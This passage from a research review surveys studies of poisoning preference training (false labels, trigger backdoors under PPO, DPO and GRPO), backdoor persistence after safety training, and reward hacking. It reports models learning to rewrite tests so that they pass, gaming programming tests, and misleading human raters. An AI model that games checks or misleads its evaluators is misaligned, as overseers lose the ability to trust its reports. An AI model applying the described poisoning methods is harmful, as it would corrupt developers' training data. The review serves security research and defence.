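A model that has had some safety training rarely gives harmful answers to dangerous requests, so PPO has few of them to reinforce. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead targets the length of answers, which avoids this problem because PPO always has longer and shorter answers to compare. An attacker might want long answers because companies usually charge for a model's output by the token (a word or piece of a word).

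In one experiment, researchers took a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, reversed 5% of its harmlessness labels, and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO. They used no trigger. In one version, they reversed labels at random among pairs in which the shorter response had won. In the other, called RankPoison, they chose pairs whose responses differed greatly in length but received similar scores from an honestly trained reward model.

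With honest labels, the policy's answers averaged 63 tokens. Random reversal raised the average to 74 and RankPoison raised it to 86. The RankPoison policy wrote a longer answer than the policy trained on honest labels on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% for random reversal. RankPoison lengthened answers by more than a third through a modest change in the reward model, which no longer favoured shorter responses. It scored the longer response higher in 50% of test pairs, up from 42% with honest labels.

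RankPoison raised the share of harmful answers by about a third, from 7.4% to 9.9%, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it preserves safety. The reward model's accuracy on harmlessness fell by only one percentage point. Reversing labels at random raised the share of harmful answers further, to 13.7%, so carefully selecting which labels to reverse made the attack both stronger and harder to notice.

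They also tried a backdoor triggered by any question beginning with "How". The policy wrote longer answers than the honest model on 70% of such questions and 54% of other prompts. Rando and Tramèr's design relies on raters adding a strange word to hundreds of prompts, but many raters can only rank responses, and the repeated word would be easy to find. The "How" trigger avoids both problems because such questions are already in the data.

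Developers often train on public preference datasets, and an attacker who can contribute to one can submit whole comparisons, choosing the responses as well as the labels. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a model to praise or criticise a particular target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 built from Reddit votes, an increase of 1%, and 2,000 to Anthropic's 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness, an increase of 4.6%. Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the planted responses by revising good ones to mention the target.

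The corrupted reward models scored a planted response above the one people originally preferred in 80–95% of test pairs on average, depending on the dataset and whether the response praised or criticised the target. Reward models trained on the original data did so in 14–67%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72–73%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the policy by repeated best-of-N selection. In each of three rounds, they sampled 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on those responses. They counted an attack as successful if the planted opinion became steadily more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked responses after the third round. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, opinion and dataset. In ten of the 12 cases of praise, the top-ranked response praised the target on at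 least 95% of prompts. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it never passed 3%. These figures can overstate how often the policy would express the opinion without this selection, because the corrupted reward model chose the responses counted.

The attack's success depended heavily on the base frequency, which is how often the model expressed the planted opinion before the first round of selection. The attack worked whenever this exceeded 5.3% of responses. This fits the arithmetic of best-of-N. If a behaviour is spread evenly over the prompts, 32 samples have an 82% chance of containing at least one example at a base frequency of 5.3%, but only a 15% chance at 0.5%. The reward model also mattered. With one exception, the attack failed when the reward model put the planted response first in less than 82.8% of comparisons.

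Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the planted responses into the SFT data, which helped the attack reach that frequency, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false preference data. It does show that the poisoned reward model was necessary. When they used a reward model trained on unfalsified preferences to select among the same responses, it seldom selected the planted opinion until most of the responses contained it.

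### Training directly on false labels

DPO does not wait for the policy to produce a bad response. The preference data already contain one, and a false label marks it as the response to favour. For a single comparison, the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the policy, is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)-\hat r(x,y^+)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\Big],$$

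where r̂ is DPO's implied reward. The part in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(·) sets the size of the change. It is close to 0 when the policy already agrees with the label and close to 1 when it strongly disagrees. If the policy gives the harmless response a lead of three points, a correct label has a weight of about 5% and a reversed label has a weight of about 95%. False labels therefore have the most influence on comparisons that the policy would otherwise get confidently right.

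Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used this property to choose which labels to reverse. They first trained a model on honest labels from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They then ranked the comparisons by how strongly this model agreed with each label, added a trigger to those at the top, and reversed their labels. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the trained models' answers to 200 triggered prompts from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for LLaMA-2 7B after five passes through the data:

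| False labels | Chosen at random | Chosen by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Falsifying the most influential 0.5% of labels did as much damage to DPO as falsifying 4% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore describe DPO as much easier to poison than PPO. But DPO needs fewer false labels than PPO only when the attacker can choose which comparisons to falsify. When the false labels are random, the two methods have similar thresholds, at around 4–5%.

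Rando and Tramèr had found little benefit from choosing comparisons in a similar way. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning protect it from efficient attacks. This is plausible, because the reward model merges all the labels into one scoring rule before PPO applies it to new responses, and by then a few well-chosen pairs have lost most of their individual influence. In DPO, the same pairs train the policy directly. However, the comparison between the two methods is not controlled. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for one or two passes, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues ran DPO for up to five, and their 0.5% attack had hardly any effect after two.

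The selective attack also requires much more access than a rater has, because the attacker needs the whole dataset and a copy of the model, or at least a similar one. The most influential comparisons for LLaMA-2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models in the study, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top comparisons at the 0.5% level.

Without a trigger, attackers who selected which labels to falsify still had to falsify 25% of the data to match the effect of falsifying 50% at random. A trigger reduces the number of false labels needed because honestly labelled examples rarely contain it and so don't contradict the false ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that lowering β, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, made the models easier to poison, as the theory predicts.

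#### The rate is not everything

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they added a trigger to 3% of Anthropic's comparisons and rewrote the chosen responses to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. Across the four targets, the trigger raised the frequency of the mention by an average of less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were generally more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family, but LLaMA-2 13B was far more resistant than LLaMA-2 7B.

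In another set of experiments, they reversed labels on 5% of a dataset that scores responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The trigger then cut helpfulness scores by 21–58%, depending on the model, but honesty scores by no more than 12%. In both sets of experiments, nearly all the models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

The effect depended heavily on the trigger. At the same poisoning rate, the share of LLaMA-3 8B's answers that mentioned Tesla was about 6 percentage points higher than an honestly trained model's when the trigger was an ordinary question, and 97 points higher when it was an out-of-place word. Rando and Tramèr had seen no such difference in their reward models.

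Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the frequency of a mention rises roughly linearly with that share, and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large effect. However, their fit for LLaMA-3 8B and Tesla implies that a small amount has very little effect for this target and trigger. The fit is ln f = 143r − 7.41, where f is the frequency and r the poisoned share, both as fractions. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, but the frequency without poison is only 0.06%. It is still only 0.12% at 0.5% poison, and reaches about 4.4% at 3%.

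Poisoned models could also respond to triggers that were absent from the training data. Fu and colleagues marked honest comparisons with the year 2022 or 2023, and falsified ones with 2024 or 2025. LLaMA-3 8B then scored 63 for helpfulness on prompts marked with the earlier two years and 27 on prompts marked with the later two. It scored 28 on prompts marked 2026, a year that was not used in training. Blocking the exact trigger from the dataset might therefore leave the backdoor usable.

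#### Preferring a response without producing it

A high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee success even with DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) falsified 10% of the preference pairs in Anthropic's data so that models would express a negative attitude towards artificial intelligence whenever a prompt concerned it. They then trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the data with DPO.

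Both models learned the false preference almost perfectly. After training, Pythia gave the planted response a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the falsified pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts about AI, the negative attitude appeared in 30% of Pythia's answers and 7% of Qwen's, up from 1% for each.

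Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because DPO's objective compares two responses without directly making either one likely. Any particular paragraph has a tiny probability, so suppose the planted response starts at 10⁻⁴⁰ and its rival at 10⁻³⁸. If training lowers the rival to 10⁻⁴² and leaves the planted response unchanged, the planted response becomes 100 times as likely as its rival, but the model is no more likely to write it than before. When Wu and colleagues used SFT, which directly makes the example responses more likely, their attacks on other tasks succeeded in 82–100% of tests with 2–10% of the data poisoned.

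Another possible explanation is that the models memorised the training pairs without generalising to other prompts, since Wu and colleagues measured the preference on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts. They also ran each configuration only once. Either way, a developer would have had little reason for suspicion, because Qwen's score on a helpfulness test rose from 58% to 77% during the same training.

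### How many false labels an attacker needs in theory

The experiments give thresholds for particular datasets, while *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to any dataset to bring the trained policy within a given distance of a target policy. The attacker is assumed to know the whole training setup and to be able to construct almost any comparison. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the bounds depend on the penalty's strength, β, and on the gap between the target and the starting model. For DPO, they depend on the size of the parameters of both policies and on how much data the developer already has.

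Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarise the result as a required number of false comparisons that grows in proportion to the original dataset. If so, the attacker must control a certain share of the data, and a fixed number of false comparisons has less effect as the dataset grows. An attacker who needed 5%, for example, would have to falsify about 2,100 of Anthropic's 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, but 50,000 in a dataset of a million.

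Nika and colleagues also found that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than RLHF does when the target is far from that model, so DPO may not always be the weaker method. The attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues only had to make responses to triggered prompts more harmful, while the theoretical attacker wants to control the whole policy.

Yang and colleagues analyse an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. They consider simplified policies in which a list of numerical features represents each response, and the features determine its probability. In this setting, reversing a label adds a fixed amount to the gradient of the DPO loss, whatever the policy currently is. The size of that amount is at most 2β. Let g† be the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target policy, which measures how strongly the honest labels pull the policy away from the target. The false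 labels must cancel that pull, so their number must be at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

For a fixed g†, the attacker needs more false labels when β is lower. Pathmanathan and colleagues observed that a lower β makes poisoning easier. The two results don't conflict, because g† changes with β and their attacker had no exact target policy to reach.

The bound is a minimum. The attacker can only reverse labels on existing comparisons, and there may be no set of reversals that leads to the target. Determining whether one exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large dataset. Yang and colleagues proposed two practical algorithms and tested them on small samples of the Reddit preference data. They chose some labels to reverse, computed the target that those reversals would produce, and checked whether the algorithms could identify the reversed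 labels from the target. In a sample of 50 comparisons, both algorithms found all seven reversed labels. Training with those labels reversed produced a policy about 19 times further from the honest policy than from the target. The tests show that an attacker can find a suitable set when one exists, but because Yang and colleagues built each problem to have a solution, it remains unclear how often one would exist for a harmful target chosen in advance.

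### How far the thresholds apply to real training

The threshold of about 5% for PPO dates from 2023. Of the experiments above, only those of Rando and Tramèr and of Wang and colleagues used PPO, and both trained models that are old and small by 2026 standards. Later researchers mostly used DPO, which needs less computing power. They showed that the threshold can fall to 0.5% with well-chosen labels and that it varies greatly with the model, the trigger and the behaviour, but they did not repeat the PPO experiment on a larger model. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, but the largest tested had 14 billion parameters. This is weak evidence about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from a mixture of human ratings, automatic tests and AI judges.

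In these experiments, programs reversed the labels or language models rewrote the responses, with no malicious person involved. They did this with perfect consistency, which a person working through hundreds of comparisons might not manage. A real rater could be more dangerous in other ways. Rando and Tramèr point out that the responses in their data came from Anthropic's earlier models rather than from the ones they attacked. Their simulated attacker therefore couldn't try out prompts and keep those that drew harmful answers from the model in training, as a rater in a live project could.

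The researchers also assumed that nobody checks the labels. Checking would greatly weaken an attack by individual raters. Suppose 5% of raters are malicious, and two more randomly chosen raters judge every comparison that an attacker has labelled. If honest raters always choose the harmless response, they outvote the attacker about 90% of the time. The trigger would then appear mostly with correct labels, and the reward model would learn to give harmful answers low scores even when the trigger was present. Honest raters make mistakes, so the real protection would be smaller. It would disappear if the attacker could alter the dataset after the raters had finished.

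Rando and Tramèr's attack also depends on developers reusing the raters' prompts for PPO. If developers used fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during PPO, so the corrupted reward model could not reward harmful answers to prompts containing it. Fresh prompts would not stop an attack like the one on answer length, which needs no trigger.

Whether an attacker could reach these rates depends on where the labels come from. One worker might produce 212 false labels unnoticed, but falsifying 5% of a large dataset would take a coordinated group, a dishonest supplier or access to the files. False feedback is easier to submit in bulk when it comes from a product's users, and Rando and Tramèr warn that checking such feedback would be even harder. Defences have received less attention than attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies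 a lack of training methods that withstand deliberately chosen false labels, as opposed to random mistakes, and proposes versions of DPO intended to do so.

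## Experiments in which the model is already poisoned before the ratings begin

PPO can reinforce only the answers that the policy writes, which helps explain why the attackers in Rando and Tramèr's experiment had to falsify so many labels. An attacker who poisoned an earlier stage of training doesn't have this problem, because the model already produces the bad response when the ratings begin. Preference training could then remove the behaviour or strengthen it. Sanderson and colleagues tested this most directly.

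### A backdoor under honest and false labels

Researchers planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in four models: Meta's Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). The SFT data included 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. In a random share of these, they added an ordinary English phrase to the request as a trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase, while it still refused nearly all harmful requests without it.

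They then trained the poisoned models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, using either DPO or a reward model and PPO. Some runs used honest labels. In others, they added the same phrase to a share of the prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Afterwards they gave the models 250 new harmful requests and read the answers. They counted any affirmative reply as compliance, even one with no harmful detail, so they also scored the answers with a reward model trained on honest labels.

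With honest labels, both DPO and PPO brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models. The honest comparisons didn't include the trigger, so the models must have applied what they learned from ordinary harmful requests to the triggered ones. The covariance formula can't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately.

False labels kept the backdoor alive. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO, with the approximate number of poisoned examples worked out from the sizes of the two datasets:

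| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Comparisons falsified for DPO | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages together and conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the stages. The sum is misleading because the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, but the conclusion holds, since the split attack also used fewer poisoned examples, about 450 against 640. They describe the attack in the last row as having a larger budget, yet it used the fewest poisoned examples of any attack that worked, so its lower success may be due to a shortage of false labels.

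With PPO, honest labels removed the SFT backdoor, and falsifying 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect when the SFT data were clean. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the SFT data and the labels, compliance rose sharply in the three larger models. In Llama-3 8B, with 5% of the labels false, poisoning only 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) made the triggered answers clearly more harmful.

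The smallest model resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the labels falsified. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity. But the same model learned the backdoor easily through DPO, and one resistant model is weak evidence that size affects resistance.

DPO and PPO differ because they get harmful answers from different sources. In DPO, the harmful answer is already in the comparison, whereas in PPO the policy has to generate it. At 5%, about 2,100 prompts contain the trigger. A policy that initially complies with 90% of them generates about 1,900 harmful answers per pass through the data for the corrupted reward model to reward, while a policy that has learned to refuse generates almost none.

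A further experiment used different triggers in the SFT data and the preference data, and its results fit this account. With DPO, the preference-data trigger worked well by itself. With PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the preference-data trigger had almost none. However, only 3% of the labels in this PPO run were false, which may have been too few even if the triggers had matched.

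#### Removed or only dormant?

Most of Sanderson and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that honest preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. In the two-stage runs where the backdoor reappeared, the false labels were present from the start of preference training, so the backdoor had never been suppressed.

In one test, an honest DPO stage came between the poisoned SFT and PPO with 5% false labels, and the backdoor did not return in Llama-3 8B or Qwen3 8B. A backdoor planted during the DPO stage, however, survived into PPO. Honest DPO removed the SFT backdoor as far as this test could detect, though some other form of retraining might still bring it back.

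### Two conflicting results at 5%

Rando and Tramèr had produced a working backdoor through PPO with 5% of the labels falsified, the same rate at which Sanderson and colleagues' reward-model poisoning failed. The most obvious explanation is that Rando and Tramèr also used the corrupted data for SFT by default. SFT had therefore already trained their policy to give harmful answers to triggered prompts before PPO began, which made their attack closer to the combined attack.

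This can't be the full explanation, because Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote, without giving figures, that the attack also works with honest SFT data. If the footnote is right, something else must also differ between the two experiments.

The most likely candidate is the base frequency of harmful answers. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on thousands of explicit refusals. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned theirs on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset. Zhang, Rando and colleagues noted in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that some of those responses are unsafe. A model trained on them probably gives harmful answers occasionally, even without poisoning. At the 1% assumed in the earlier calculation, PPO has about 21 harmful answers to reinforce, but at 0.01% it would probably have none.

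Other differences could matter too. Rando and Tramèr's trigger was an out-of-place word, a kind of trigger that Fu and colleagues found far more effective than an ordinary question in their DPO experiments. Sanderson and colleagues used newer models and trained only a small set of added parameters during PPO. The two teams also measured different things. Rando and Tramèr used a reward model to score how harmful answers were and didn't count how many complied. The explanation based on base frequency fits the most evidence, but no one has tested it by repeating both experiments while changing one factor at a time.

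### Poison that honest training leaves behind

It seems surprising that honest labels removed a backdoor, given the best-known earlier work. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to have backdoors and found that later safety training on clean data could fail to remove them. Zhang and colleagues questioned how realistic this setup was, because the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and an attacker may never get that kind of access.

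They therefore poisoned the pretraining data, which developers collect from the open web and can't check by hand. They trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied SFT and DPO with clean data. They tried four attacks:

- With a trigger in the prompt, the model produces gibberish.
- With a trigger, it repeats the text of its prompt, which might be confidential.
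- With a trigger, it complies with harmful requests.
- Without any trigger, it favours a chosen product or a false fact, such as the Yangtze being longer than the Nile.

Three of the four attacks survived SFT and DPO. Some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and the gibberish attack had a clear effect even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data were poisoned. The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Models with that backdoor were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

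Another possible explanation is the content of the clean preference data. It contained many comparisons between harmful and harmless answers, but few if any that would penalise a preference for one brand of printer. Training on honest labels can be expected to remove a behaviour only if the labels are relevant to it, directly or through generalisation. This would also explain Sanderson and colleagues' result, since they used a harmlessness dataset to try to remove a backdoor for harmful compliance.

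*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a later experiment that hid product recommendations in the written reasoning of a few training examples, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. A poisoned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters made the planted recommendation in 60% of relevant answers. After the researchers trained it with DPO on 10,000 clean comparisons, all about mathematics, the rate fell to 56% after one pass and 51% after two. Even this small fall may not reflect targeted unlearning, because the model's score on a mathematics test also dropped, from 64% to 51%.

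*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the threat from pretraining is larger than it had seemed. In its experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that triggers gibberish output in models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. One hundred documents were not enough at any model size.

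They also tested how well such backdoors survive further training, using a second set of models in which the trigger caused a switch from English to German. Further clean pretraining weakened this backdoor slowly. Training on German questions with English answers, which was meant to imitate safety training, worked much faster. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples were enough to cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and a similar procedure brought an open model's rate to almost zero. This was SFT rather than RLHF, and the examples addressed exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples so well.

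### Predicting which behaviour a faulty judge will reinforce

A judge may also mislabel responses by mistake rather than on purpose. If a model starts training with several bad habits, the judge may overlook some of them more often than others. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether it is possible to predict before training which habit will take over.

Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, as the policy and had it solve mathematics problems. An AI judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Some such judges wrongly accept an answer that consists only of an opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or an assertion that the answer is correct. The researchers collected 14 such patterns and measured how often each of seven judges falsely approved each pattern on 471 problems.

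The policy almost never produced these patterns by itself (only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of them), so Lyu and colleagues seeded them into a short SFT stage of 2,000 examples. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and across three versions of the data it appeared once at each rate. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how the judge rated it.

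Before each run, the researchers calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying its base frequency by its false approval rate. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

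Suppose a pattern makes up 4% of the policy's answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Each step has 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded bad answers is

$$256\times 0.04\times 0.60\approx 6.1.$$

The lowest figure for any pattern exploited in the 36 main runs was 1.92, so this one would be well within the dangerous range. If the policy produced it in only 0.3% of answers, the figure would be about 0.5, and no pattern with a figure that low took over. The time of takeover also followed exposure closely. In the runs with exploitation, the step at which the pattern took over was roughly 280 divided by this figure, or about step 45 in the example.

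Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false approval rate and base frequency. That pattern had the highest false approval rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest base frequency in only two. In five, it led on neither measure.

The three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation, even though they used the judge that was most easily fooled. The runs with the xVerify judge also showed none, although their policies had been seeded in the same way. xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Exploitation in these experiments required both a bad habit and a judge that approved it, as in Sanderson and colleagues' PPO attack.

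A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model its developers built it from was 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited it in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge.

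Since the seeded patterns together replaced about a quarter of the SFT examples, Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two patterns in 3–3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which exposure and one of its two factors were higher for different patterns. In one test, the policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, while the policy produced the other in 0.6% of answers and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The more common pattern had the higher exposure and took over first. In all six tests, exposure predicted which pattern would take over first and approximately when.

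However, exposure on the starting model predicts only the first takeover. In three of these six runs, the judge accepted the other pattern more often, so that pattern later replaced the first. Exposure on the starting model is a poor predictor of this replacement because the policy has changed by then.

#### Why hard problems were dangerous

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. No pattern took over on easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, not even those patterns with an exposure of more than nine rewarded answers per step.

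GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer receives an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. The advantage of an accepted answer was therefore about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An accepted brace gets a larger advantage when nearly every other answer in the group fails, and Lyu and colleagues emphasise this difference in their explanation.

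The rejected attempts matter just as much. Training discourages the pattern each time the judge rejects it, so its average advantage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where a is the false approval rate. For the pattern in the example, with a = 60%, this is +1.0 on hard problems and −0.08 on easy ones. The policy does better on easy problems by attempting them honestly, because an honest attempt passes slightly more often than the brace does. Even a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time receives only about a third as much reinforcement on easy problems as on hard ones.

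This is another form of the reward gap from the theory. A behaviour becomes more common only if the judge approves the bad answers more often than the alternatives, so a high false approval rate isn't enough. Lyu and colleagues tested a score that multiplies this average advantage by the base frequency. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly by correcting the predictions for easy problems. The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the entire contrast.

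### Cheating that returns during reinforcement learning

The researchers in that experiment planted artificial patterns on purpose, whereas *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a bad behaviour that entered the training data by accident. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. It received one file for the solution and another containing the test, and could edit both. The reward depended mainly on whether the test passed, so the model could succeed by rewriting the test to approve anything.

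To prepare models for this task, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned them on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed its test, and the cheating solutions passed. As a result, about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or just under 190, contained cheating.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during GRPO. After it, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began GRPO with cheating rates near zero and finished above 96%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model hardly cheated. This is good evidence that the few bad examples caused the later cheating.

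The form of the cheating supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without the examples, changed the target number in the puzzle. The cheating also spread to other tasks. On a standard programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gamed the visible tests in 38% of the solutions that passed them, up from 3% before any of this training.

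Exposure helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. A rewritten test always passes, so its false approval rate is 100%, while an honest attempt at a puzzle often fails. But Llama-3.1 8B never learned to cheat significantly despite the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

One of those smaller models, Llama-3.2 3B, reached a cheating rate of about 80% when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) showed cheating. That was fewer bad examples than it had seen before, but a larger share of the data. For this model, the share evidently mattered more than the number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that smaller models need a higher concentration. The absence of a trigger may also matter. Clean examples rarely train a model out of a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger,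 whereas every honest solution to a puzzle trains it away from cheating.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with cheating in 10% of the examples. Training on the test result alone again led quickly to cheating. Adding a second reward, which a model learned from the example solutions, kept cheating rare while the policy still improved at the puzzles.

### Is GRPO immune?

Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it essentially immune when a rule scores the answers. There are then no preference labels to falsify. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Khalifa and colleagues didn't involve preference labels either, so they don't contradict this claim, but they show how narrow it is. In both, GRPO took a bad behaviour that was rare after SFT and made it dominant, because the judge approved it or it passed the test.

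The protection comes from the source of the reward, not from GRPO. Developers can also use GRPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and false labels could then corrupt the scores just as they do for PPO. An AI judge trained on corrupted preferences could carry the same errors into training, even if the GRPO stage used no preference labels. Neither team tested these cases, but GRPO has no mechanism for detecting wrong scores. Sanderson and colleagues mention an exception, in which an attacker can tamper with answers while untrusted computers generate them.

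### From AI judges to human raters

Lyu and colleagues used only models as judges, so applying their result to people is an inference. The basic arithmetic should carry over, since an answer must be written before a person or a model can approve it. The threshold of 1.92 almost certainly won't carry over, because it comes from one small policy trained for 300 steps at a particular learning rate, with no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point.

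People also make different mistakes from the judges in these experiments. No careful rater would accept a lone brace as the solution to an equation, but many might accept a fluent wrong proof or a script with its security check switched off. A person might become suspicious after seeing the same trick fifty times, whereas the judges didn't change during training. In ordinary RLHF, that suspicion would help only if developers collected new labels and retrained the reward model, because the policy trains against a fixed reward model based on the raters' earlier judgements.

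Most importantly, in RLHF raters usually choose the better of two answers, while Lyu and colleagues' judges passed or failed each answer separately. A rater who would approve a wrong answer on its own may still reject it beside a correct one. But on hard questions both answers will often be wrong, and the rater can then only choose the more convincing one.

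## Experiments on how often human raters approve wrong answers

In 2017, a robot that OpenAI was training on human feedback to grasp objects learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators. The training method came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which non-experts compared short stretches of behaviour, and their feedback covered less than 1% of what the system did.

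Nothing suggests that these raters were biased or malicious. They approved failed grasps because the camera hid the gap, and a view from the side would have changed their minds. But this example doesn't show how often raters make such mistakes, or whether they also make them when judging text. Later experiments measured this by asking people to judge answers that the researchers could check.

### Approval without correctness

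The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Lang and colleagues, whose theory covers raters with a partial view, call it the work closest to their own. The paper distinguishes three rewards: true correctness, which careful checking without a time limit would establish; the verdict of a single rater in limited time; and the training reward, an automatic stand-in for the rater. If the stand-in shares the raters' weaknesses, a policy that learns to exploit it may also fool people.

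Wen and colleagues used two tasks for which they already had the right answers. In the reading task, LLaMA-2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

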